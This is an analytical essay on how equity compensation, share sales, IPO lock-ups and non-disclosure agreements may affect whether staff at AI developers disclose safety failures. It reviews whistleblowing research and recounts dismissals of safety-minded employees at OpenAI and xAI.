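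Employees can't easily share the risk of disclosing a failure in this way. Perhaps five people know about a botched safety test, and they can't circulate a petition without revealing confidential information to everyone they ask. If the story appears in a newspaper, the company has only five people to question. Wealth and a good reputation may help them, but they can't hide among hundreds of colleagues.

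Staff at Anthropic came somewhat closer to criticizing their own employer in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned with his warning about human extinction, several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. They did so before the listing, when they had a great deal to lose if the warning scared investors. This is better evidence than the July letter was that people with large stakes will say unwelcome things under their own names. But they mainly endorsed a general warning about where AI is heading.

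## What studies of other companies found about share pay and whistleblowing

The letters and resignations of 2026 show that some people with large stakes in AI companies spoke up, but not how many more would have spoken if they had owned less. To find that out, researchers need data from many companies on what went wrong and what the staff held. They have had such data mainly for accounting fraud at listed American companies, where they can identify suspected cases from shareholders' lawsuits and find the number of options granted in annual reports.

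### Options at companies accused of misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 784 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misreporting its finances between 1996 and 2011. The suits involved 663 companies. For comparison, the researchers took every company without such an allegation from a large database on executive pay. They measured the options each company granted to rank-and-file employees, meaning staff below the top executives, as a percentage of all its shares. Posner (2016) gave the averages on a law firm's blog:

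| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Never accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused, while it went on | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it came out | 1.67% |

While they were misreporting, the accused companies granted about 50% more options than the others. The study suggests that managers may have wanted to discourage employees from reporting them. A company that overstates its profits usually does so to keep its share price up, so employees with options lose money if the truth comes out.

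However, most of the gap existed before the misreporting began. The accused companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the comparison group, and the difference later grew to 0.87. The comparison is rough because the figure for the other companies covers the whole period, but something besides a wish to buy silence must explain the earlier gap. Fast-growing companies may both pay more in options and be more tempted to exaggerate their results. The later rise could also have an innocent explanation, since options look like a cheap way to pay people when a share price is high.

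A second result is more relevant to AI developers, which grant equity to attract staff and may discourage disclosure without intending to. Among the accused companies, those where an employee blew the whistle to a regulator or the press had granted options over 1.37% of their stock during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at those where no employee did. The options that staff had accumulated came to 3.47% of the stock in the first group and 6.14% in the second. The overall average of 2.49% in the table is higher than both 1.37% and 2.44%, so it must cover a somewhat different set of companies or years.

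Rajgopal concluded from this that "even a small increase in stock-based incentives" can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. He said so in a press release carried by Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), but in the paper he and his co-authors called their evidence "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone had spoken or kept quiet. In a published *Discussion of* their work, Richard Sloan agreed that the evidence was largely circumstantial and found it "puzzling in several respects".

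The pattern could have other causes. A hospital chain may grant few options and also do a lot of business with the government, which pays rewards to people who expose fraud against it. Its employees might then come forward because of the rewards. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since employees who sense trouble may lose faith in the company and cash in their options early, which would lower their holdings. And staff who trust their managers may keep their options longer and also see less to report.

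The small sums involved are a further reason for doubt. At a listed company worth $10 billion with 10,000 employees, options over 2.44% of the stock would cover $24,400 of shares per employee, compared with $13,700 at 1.37%. If the share price rose by 20%, the average employee would gain $4,880 in the first case and $2,740 in the second. Few people would decide whether to risk their career over a difference of about $2,100. Several years of grants add up to more, and the employees who knew about the fraud may have held far more than the average. Even so, other differences between the companies probably explain part of the result.

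The measured effect of options could also be too small, because the researchers could study only misreporting that led to a lawsuit. If options kept everyone at a company quiet and the fraud never came out, that company would count as honest.

### What exposing fraud cost, and what rewards changed

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed about 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10%.

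Among the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure, or had seen their duties change significantly. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said that Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". The sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the percentage is imprecise. It may also understate the danger, as the authors point out, because the sample includes only people who thought speaking was worth the risk, and those who expected worse presumably kept quiet.

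The study also tested whether share ownership makes employees more willing to expose fraud. If owners want fraud found, employees with valuable options should behave like other owners. The study counted employees as owners at companies where option holdings averaged more than $6,699 per person, which was the top quarter of companies. The results didn't change, and people with a financial stake in the company, taken together, were still no more likely to expose fraud. This gives no support to the idea that ownership makes employees more likely to expose fraud. But the test is a poor guide to whether options silence employees, because it grouped them with shareholders, analysts and auditors.

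Rewards seem to have had a much clearer effect. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The American government pays for much of the country's healthcare, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Employees in three such cases in the sample had already received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years.

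Dyck and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. If the chance of a reward had attracted baseless accusations, healthcare should have had more weak lawsuits, but it had fewer. Employees in other regulated industries were not noticeably more likely to come forward, so a sense of public duty in sensitive industries does not seem to explain the difference. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, perhaps because more of their staff could see what executives were doing, but allowing for this did not shrink the healthcare effect. Healthcare workers might still differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

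By contrast, they found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies had increased the number who came forward, though their data ended only two years after it passed. If the rewards explain the difference in healthcare, many employees elsewhere probably knew about a fraud and stayed silent because they would gain little by reporting it and could lose their careers. This makes it more believable that equity could also affect the decision, although a reward of $35 million is a far stronger incentive than the options most of these employees held.

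Employees also seem more willing to speak up after leaving the company. *When Employees Speak Up*, a 2026 conference paper on staff who testify anonymously in shareholders' fraud lawsuits, describes these witnesses as mostly former employees, whom the company can no longer fire. They appear more often in suits against companies with less satisfied staff, according to the abstract in ABFER's *Annual Conference* program, so loyalty probably keeps some people quiet too.

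### What people revealed when secrecy agreements became narrower

Researchers have better evidence about secrecy agreements than about equity, because three American states changed their laws, and companies there could be compared with companies elsewhere before and after each change. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide certain unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. In this research, "non-disclosure agreements" include both confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements.

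Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, did this with millions of reviews that employees posted on the website Glassdoor between 2015 and 2021. Other new laws on harassment took effect in the same states at about the same time and might also have changed the reviews. The researchers therefore also compared industries where most workers sign non-disclosure agreements, such as finance, with industries where fewer do, such as construction. If the agreements had been suppressing bad news, reviews should have worsened most in finance and similar industries.

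In the study's final version, published in 2026, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24% after the laws took effect, according to Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their workplace and no more on its good points. They also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Conditions at work might have worsened at the same time, but the laws gave companies no obvious reason to treat people worse.

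The 2022 version attributed 20–30% of the effects to news coverage of non-disclosure agreements. Employees often don't know what the law allows them to say, and some seem to have spoken because the subject was in the news. The agreements may also have a larger effect than these figures, because Glassdoor's reviews are anonymous and people bound by an agreement could already post there at some risk.

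Press articles are more direct evidence than anonymous reviews of whether employees tell newspapers about failures. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) counted press articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws changed, companies based in the three states received about 0.24 more articles each quarter than they otherwise would have, or roughly one more a year for a company that previously had about 16 a year. The increase was in articles on subjects such as lawsuits, crime and corporate responsibility, while financial news did not change. More of the articles cited employees or anonymous sources, and more were negative.

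The researchers had only one year of data from before California's law took effect, and the pandemic fell in the middle of their study. They found no sign that coverage of the two groups had been diverging beforehand. Financial news did not change, which makes a general economic explanation less likely.

Only companies with an above-average number of employees showed a clear increase. Holstead and colleagues suggest this is because a company has more trouble identifying who talked when more people know about a problem. They also found that investors reacted more strongly to negative articles after the laws changed. This gives some support to the idea that employees' disclosures can lower a share price, though the effect on any one company would depend on what they revealed.

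Cheng, Li and Yang found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that whistleblower reports to the federal workplace safety agency prompted more inspections in states with the new laws. Injuries then fell at the inspected sites. But they rose at the same companies' sites in other states, perhaps because managers gave those sites less attention or moved dangerous work to them, since employees there still had to keep quiet. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, that workplace safety improved after such laws and that companies filled vacancies faster.

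Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 American start-ups from 2014 to 2022. When states weakened non-disclosure agreements in harassment cases, the start-ups hired about 8% fewer women. The fall was concentrated among junior women and at small or male-dominated companies. Some employers apparently avoided the people they thought most likely to have a complaint. An AI developer that had to tolerate more disclosure might similarly hire fewer people known to worry about safety, or keep them away from sensitive projects, as Joshua Achiam feared when he criticized the "Right to Warn" letter.

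None of these researchers measured equity, but their results support the view that silence has important causes besides shares. The agreements seem to have suppressed information across ordinary industries where most workers own little or no stock in their employer.

### Studies in which employee ownership reduced misconduct

Some studies suggest the opposite of what Call and colleagues found. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* compares Chinese companies that introduced employee share plans at different times. Fraud fell significantly after a company introduced a plan. The study traces this effect to the shares of ordinary employees, not those of executives, and attributes it to closer monitoring from inside and outside the company. *Keeping them honest?* (2024) likewise presents broad employee ownership as a way to reduce the advantage managers have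 from knowing more than shareholders.

These findings may be compatible with the American ones. A share loses value when the price falls, while a worthless option cannot lose more. Option holders can therefore gain more from a temporary boost to the price than they risk from a later collapse. Ownership may also have opposite effects at different times. An employee with shares has good reason to stop a fraud before it starts, but once the fraud has inflated the price, exposing it will cost her money. The Chinese study measured how much fraud happened, and Call and colleagues measured whether anyone exposed it.

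The type of equity seems to matter in the United States as well. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make their reported profits look better. The companies did this through business decisions, which can include cutting useful spending to meet a target, rather than accounting estimates. The effect was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely. Holderness and colleagues tested whether a shortage of cash or an overpriced stock could explain the result and concluded that neither did. This makes similar explanations for Call and colleagues' findings somewhat less likely, although a manager delaying maintenance to raise this year's profit is quite different from an employee hiding a fraud.

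Other studies have examined what people say they would do. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out two opposing predictions, that stock pay should encourage executives to stop frauds early and that it should tempt them to stay silent. It cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

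News of accounting fraud hurts shareholders far more than news of most AI failures is likely to. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. The engineer in the earlier example, who has $5 million in equity, would lose $1 million from a fall of that size, which is ten times the loss assumed there and more than the expected cost of dismissal. Prices fall this much because investors had relied on false profits to set them, whereas a failed safety test usually doesn't change the company's revenue. Employees who hide a fraud therefore have a much stronger motive to protect the share price than most employees who know about a safety failure, so Call and colleagues' results probably exaggerate this motive at AI companies.

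Staff at AI developers have far more money at stake than the employees in the fraud study, where $6,699 in options per employee was enough to put a company in the top quarter. Anthropic's average at its listing was $44 million, more than 6,000 times as much. Nobody knows how an effect measured among people with a few thousand dollars in options would change at that scale. It might grow with the sums involved, or shrink among people who have sold enough shares to be comfortable without a job.

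To match the average Anthropic employee's stake, a reward would have to be about as large as the three in the fraud study, which averaged $46.7 million. A smaller reward might be enough, because an employee who spoke up would not normally lose her whole stake. But the rewards in the study were for exposing fraud against the government, and an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful release may have no claim to one.

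Listed companies also have less control over their employees' equity than private AI developers do. Once an option at one of the companies in these studies had vested, the employee could normally exercise it and sell the share on the stock market without waiting for a tender offer. Private AI developers can threaten to exclude employees from tender offers, and OpenAI did. If company control is the main danger, studies of listed companies will tend to understate the problem.

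The biggest difference is what employees would be reporting. Misreporting profits is illegal and cheats shareholders. In *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, Van Loo (2026) argues that American whistleblower protections are strongest when employees help shareholders by reporting such wrongdoing. An employee who objects to something harmful but profitable risks looking like an enemy of the shareholders, and has less protection if she goes public. Dyck and colleagues thought that a wish to avoid legal liability was relevant in 35% of their employee fraud cases, while an evaluator who keeps quiet about a rushed but lawful safety test usually has no such liability to fear.

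The research on secrecy agreements has a similar gap. The three states' laws let people talk about certain unlawful conduct but still protected trade secrets, so they would not clearly cover a safety test that broke no law. The laws also had little measurable effect on press coverage of companies with fewer employees, where leaks are probably easier to trace. The same would probably be true of leaks about a safety test that only a few people knew about.

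AI developers could run a much closer study themselves. Anthropic engineers who joined long before the listing have far more to lose from a fall in the share price than those in the same job who joined just before it. The company could check whether the earlier recruits raise fewer concerns under their own names, after allowing for their greater experience. It already has records of share grants and reported concerns, which outside researchers lack.

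## Whether being able to sell shares changes the incentive

Unlike employees of the listed companies in the fraud studies, staff at a private AI developer may have to wait a year for the company to arrange a sale of their shares. Selling might make them more candid. An engineer who has sold half her shares can pay a lawyer and live without a salary for a few years, and she loses less if her disclosure lowers the share price. But an employee waiting for a sale might keep quiet until then to avoid annoying the company or lowering the price.

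Both predictions can be true of the same person. In the earlier example, a former employee with $5 million in vested shares expected to lose 7% of her holding by publicizing a failure, because she expected the price to fall 2% and saw a 5% chance that the company would cancel her shares. Suppose the company now holds one tender offer a year, at a steady price, and lets her sell up to $2 million in shares at each one.

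| When she speaks | Shares she still holds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | $5 million | $350,000 |
| After the first sale | $3 million | $210,000 |
| After the second sale | $1 million | $70,000 |
| After the third sale | None | $0 |

Each sale reduces the money she would lose by speaking, but until she has sold all her shares, she can reduce that loss further by waiting for the next sale. If she waits for all three, her warning comes at least two years late, which is no use if the company plans to release the dangerous model next month.

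Selling shares changes the incentive less for a current employee. The engineer with $3 million vested and $2 million unvested faced an expected cost of about $850,000. If she sold $2 million of her vested shares, the cost would fall only to $710,000, because she can't sell the unvested shares she would lose if the company dismissed her. The cash would still make dismissal much easier to bear.

### Who controls a tender offer

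Start-ups typically want to control who owns their shares, as Business Insider noted in its coverage of OpenAI's leaked contracts, so their staff can't just find a buyer themselves. A tender offer is an exception that the company chooses to make. The company sets the date and the limits, and it can require people to have held their equity for a minimum time. If staff offer more shares than the investors want, the company decides whose shares to sell first. The investors negotiate the price and the total amount, and an employee decides only whether to sell and how much.

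OpenAI used these powers against people who had left. Its early rules capped former employees' sales at $2 million, compared with $10 million for current employees, and penalized those who had joined competitors, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024). In June 2024, the month of the "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI told staff that it had changed its policy so that current and former employees could "participate equally", according to a CNBC report cited by Goldman.

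The next sale fell slightly short of that. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million in shares to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, if they had received the equity more than two years earlier. SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion, while the eligible shares were worth about $2 billion. Current employees had priority and could all sell the full $10 million. OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each, which had previously been the most they could sell. If everyone had tried to sell, up to $400 million in shares would have gone unsold, all of it held by former employees.

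The penalty for joining a competitor seems to have disappeared. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify for the sale. If the leaders of OpenAI's main rival could sell, an ordinary critic presumably could too.

OpenAI had loosened its rules after criticism, and it could tighten them again before a later sale. A former employee who sold $2 million in shares and still held $8 million would have needed the company's goodwill for years. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought shares from its staff instead of bringing in outside investors, which presumably also gave it more say over the price.

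### What staff did when they could sell

Staff often know well in advance that a sale is coming. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that current and former OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation, and the sale took place in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 3 February 2026 that Anthropic planned a sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, and the company completed it in early April. For the roughly two months in between, anyone who hoped to sell had a reason to avoid trouble.

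A tender offer for OpenAI employees' shares was under way when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it did not close until February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Employees who blamed the turmoil for the delay would have concluded that a scandal can delay everyone's payout. That gives colleagues a reason to discourage each other from causing one, even if the company threatens nobody.

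In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, according to Allocations, a company that sets up funds for investing in private companies. Each could sell up to $30 million, and the average was about $11 million. Roughly 75 people sold the maximum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The sellers who still worked at OpenAI made up at most about 15% of its workforce. Many of the other employees had probably not held their equity long enough to sell.

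Employees who sold as much as they could did not necessarily end up with a less valuable stake. An employee with $30 million in vested OpenAI shares in December 2024 could have sold $10 million, the most the company allowed. By October 2025 the company's valuation had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion. If her remaining shares kept pace, they were worth about $64 million. She could then have sold another $30 million, again the maximum. She would still have had about $34 million in shares, more than the $30 million she started with, and $40 million in cash before tax.

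In 2024, losing her shares could have wiped out almost everything she had. A year later, it would have cost her less than half her wealth. These two sales made it much easier for her to be candid if people keep quiet for fear of being left with little, but made no difference if they keep quiet because of the amount they could lose. Fear of being left with little is the more plausible explanation for sums this large, since few people with $40 million in the bank worry about covering their living expenses.

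Selling can have this effect only on people who want to sell, and many at Anthropic did not. In the sale that ended in April 2026, staff offered fewer shares than investors were ready to buy, so several investors received fewer than they had asked for, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg report. Holding on paid off, as Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by May.

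An employee who turns down a chance to sell has little reason to fear exclusion from the next sale, so the second prediction doesn't apply to her either. But she may have kept her shares because she thinks highly of the company, in which case she is also less likely to believe she has found a serious failure. It is therefore hard to learn much by comparing employees who sold with those who didn't. If the sellers were more outspoken, it might be because of the cash or because they had trusted the company less to begin with.

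Some sellers at OpenAI also moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and give the donor an immediate tax deduction. This removes the shares from donors' own wealth faster than a capped tender offer could, but donors may still want a high share price so that the charities receive more.

### The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Fore. An xAI engineer with SpaceX shares has less reason than an Anthropic engineer to worry that news of an AI failure will make her poorer, because much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites. She could still lose her unvested shares if the company dismissed her.

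Anthropic followed on 19 November with its record $81.3 billion listing. Under its draft prospectus of 17 November, existing shareholders were to sell only 23.6 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or less than 3%. Nearly all other existing shareholders would be able to sell only later, on the open market.

According to Cameron, the filings show over 1.1 billion other awards besides the staff's 1.8 billion options. At the listing price of $83 a share, the options would bring a gain of about $144 billion and the other awards would be worth about $91 billion. The total, $235 billion, is close to Fore's estimate of $232 billion for staff wealth. A few days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) put the staff's gains at $430 billion in its headline. Including the seven founders, who have about $20 billion each, would explain most of the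 difference.

Estimates of how many early employees hold at least $100 million also vary, from 400 to 600. All these figures are outsiders' estimates and probably include unvested equity. An employee deciding whether to speak would want to know how much of her own equity she could keep if the company dismissed her, but she can't learn that from these estimates.

The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. In the end it chose a series of releases that MarketWatch set out from the final prospectus:

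| Date | Shares newly eligible for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

At $83, the 315 million shares that staff and other non-founder insiders could sell on the first day were worth about $26 billion. More shares become eligible for sale after each later earnings report, roughly every two weeks, until all can be sold about a year after the listing. The four releases after the first day also include Class N shares, which belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners.

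Outsiders can't tell how much the staff sold on the first day. Some had an incentive to wait, because the five analysts who recommended the shares expected them to reach about $116 on average (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, so anyone who followed the analysts' advice had lost money by the weekend.

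### What a listing changes

Once the lock-up after a listing ends, a former Anthropic employee can sell her shares to anyone without asking the company. The company can't leave her out of a sale, give current staff priority or set a lower limit on how much former staff can sell. This removes the threat that OpenAI made in 2024 to the former employee who hired a lawyer, and it is the clearest way a listing makes speaking out safer. Current staff gain less, because the company can still dismiss them and decide when they may trade. A listing also brings some legal protection for whistleblowers that employees of private companies may lack.

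A listing makes the effect of a disclosed failure on the share price much more visible. The valuation of a private company changes only when it raises money or holds a tender offer. If a newspaper reports a failed safety test in March, investors may have forgotten it by a funding round in October, whereas employees of a listed company can look up the share price that afternoon.

Employees would have trouble working out how a safety story had affected the share price, because a 2% fall would hardly stand out after swings like those of Anthropic's first two days of trading. Colleagues might still blame the person who spoke for whatever happened to the price that day.

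A lock-up also sets dates when the company's reputation matters more than usual. Suppose an Anthropic engineer has 60,000 vested shares, worth about $5 million at $83 each. She could sell 6,000 on the first day and, according to Fore, another 21,000 after the annual results. If she publicized a failure the week before the second date and the price fell by 2%, she would get about $35,000 less for those 21,000 shares. A 10% fall would cost her $174,000.

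A loss of $35,000 is unlikely to change the mind of someone who is already risking her job. But the 1.7 billion shares in that release are worth about $141 billion at $83 each, so a 2% fall would cost their owners $2.8 billion just as they were getting ready to sell. She may therefore feel more pressure to wait because of her colleagues' shares than because of her own.

OpenAI's staff have not yet gone through any of this. The company had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026, according to a CNBC report cited by Allocations. At the time, a listing was rumored for as early as September, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, but Altman ruled out 2026. By late October, the listing was expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

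Until then, OpenAI controls who can sell, and its staff are waiting for what may be the largest payout of their lives. If the prospect of a sale keeps people quiet, the effect should be strongest in these months. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning ten weeks before its listing, so the prospect does not silence everyone. But his warning was general, and an employee with evidence of a hidden failure might be more inclined to wait.

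### Selling while knowing of a hidden failure

The US ban on insider trading makes waiting riskier for that employee than the calculations so far suggest. It covers trading on undisclosed information that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Suppose the engineer with 60,000 shares learns in January that Anthropic has hidden a serious failure. She says nothing, sells 21,000 shares after the annual results and gives her evidence to a newspaper a week later. The price then falls by 10%. Selling first saves her $174,000 at the buyers' expense. The fall is good evidence that her information was material, so she may have committed a crime. She also could not lawfully make up her losses by betting against the shares before the story appeared.

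An employee who knows about an undisclosed failure can lawfully keep her shares and stay quiet, or wait to sell until the failure is public, probably at a lower price. If she needs the money soon, she has a reason to press the company to disclose the failure. An employee in no hurry to sell has no such reason, because insider trading law doesn't punish people for staying silent.

The rule could also discourage people from finding failures. An evaluator who plans to sell next week may prefer not to open alarming test logs, since what she reads could bar her from selling. Companies often forbid staff from trading while they work on a sensitive investigation, so an engineer who volunteers to look into an incident could lose access to her money for months.

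Many failures would not meet this standard. A botched safety test that would move the price by 1% might not be material, in which case the engineer could legally sell her shares before disclosing it. But she can't be sure in advance how investors will react. The obvious people to ask are the company's lawyers, and she would have to tell them what she knew to get useful advice.

The federal rule against fraud in share sales also covers private companies. An OpenAI employee who sold shares to SoftBank in December 2024 while concealing a serious failure could in principle have faced a claim. But the buyers in a tender offer are usually large investors who can question the company directly before they pay.

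Employees of listed companies can avoid much of this difficulty with a preset trading plan. An employee instructs a broker to sell certain amounts on certain dates, at a time when she has no material inside information. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and senior officers must wait longer. The sales can go ahead whatever she learns in the meantime, so she has less reason to avoid alarming test logs. Before its listing, Anthropic reportedly considered requiring staff to use such plans.

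A plan also makes any single date less important. If the engineer sold her 21,000 shares in six monthly batches of 3,500, each would bring in about $290,000. By waiting a month to publicize a failure, she would protect one batch from a 2% fall and save less than $6,000.

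## What speaking out has cost people at AI companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Anyone timing a warning to protect their shares would have waited longer. The table compares him with six people whose employers dismissed them for reasons that remain in dispute.

| Who | What they raised, and with whom | Specific failure or general risk | Equity | What they lost |
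|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, dismissed April 2024 | Weak security, with the board | Specific | Close to $1 million, none vested | His job and that equity |
| A senior safety executive, OpenAI, dismissed January 2026 | A product launch and child safety, inside the company | Specific | Not known | Her job |
| Devin Kim, xAI, sued June 2026 | The safety of the chatbot Grok, with company leaders | Some of each | Not known | His job |
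| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, resigned September 2026 | The race to build superintelligence, in public | General | None vested at Anthropic; still holds OpenAI equity | His Anthropic equity |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, dismissed around 1 October 2026 | Monitoring of AI models and access for outside evaluators, mostly as part of their work | Some of each | Not known | Their jobs |

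### Dismissals after concerns raised inside the company

Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and technical secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarizes, HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive and gave him a formal warning for going to the board. Before dismissing him, the company also questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

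OpenAI accused him of leaking a different document, in which he had set out some ideas about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would require. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to NDTV. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. He also says the company told him that if he had not written the security memo, he would have received only a warning about the document.

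If he is right, OpenAI punished him for telling its own board about a problem, which is the mildest way of speaking out. But outsiders have only his word for what the company told him. He had given OpenAI a separate reason to dismiss him. This is common among people who raise concerns, since an employee who cares enough about safety to write to the board is also likely to discuss it with researchers elsewhere.

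Aschenbrenner lost close to $1 million in equity. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $1.25 trillion in late 2026. If he had stayed and his equity had kept pace, it would be worth roughly $14 million, most of it vested.

But his career did not suffer. By October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). Most of that money presumably belongs to his investors, but a customary 2% annual fee on it would come to $30 million. He attracted those investors after his predictions about AI became famous, so his success is weak evidence of what would happen to an ordinary engineer who spoke out.

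The next two cases are harder to assess. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The article points out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. The timing alone proves little, because a safety executive's job probably requires her to raise a serious objection every month or two, so a dismissal at any time would come within weeks of one.

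Engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in June 2026. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about Grok, according to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch and Reuters reports. His concerns reportedly included misinformation, bias, security weaknesses and dangerous answers. He was due to discuss some of them internally before his employment ended. When he sued, no court had tested his claims and xAI had not publicly answered them in detail.

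It is unclear what equity Kim held. SpaceX went public the same month, so if he lost unvested SpaceX shares, he could at least show a court what they would have been worth.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, Wang as a program manager. After the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate. Balesni worked with other AI companies on a commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor their models.

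OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. She also cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 9 October the company said it had reached its conclusion after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". But OpenAI did not describe what any of the researchers had done.

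The researchers had published their letter the day before. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", in a passage quoted by Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Each of them also gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to Forlini, he replied that "talking to METR was my job".
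- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. By Koch's account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

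These accounts are compatible with much of what OpenAI has said. "Accessing" information could refer to Wang's case and "handling" it to the other two. The disagreement may be mainly about whether the company's rules allowed what the three did, and whether it was serious enough for dismissal. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the material and the rules that applied when the researchers shared it. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former staff, but it would probably have issued a similar short statement whether its case was strong or weak.

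It is also debatable whether the three had spoken out before OpenAI dismissed them. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, withheld judgment because he did not know what they had shared or with whom. None of the three has claimed to have revealed a hidden failure to the public, and they say they were doing their jobs.

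Neither side appears to have said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity. Under ordinary vesting rules, they would have lost whatever had not vested. They probably had some vested shares, since OpenAI had told staff in December 2025 that it would end its vesting cliff. The company promised in 2024 not to cancel vested units, but that promise was about the old profit units, not the regular equity that replaced them.

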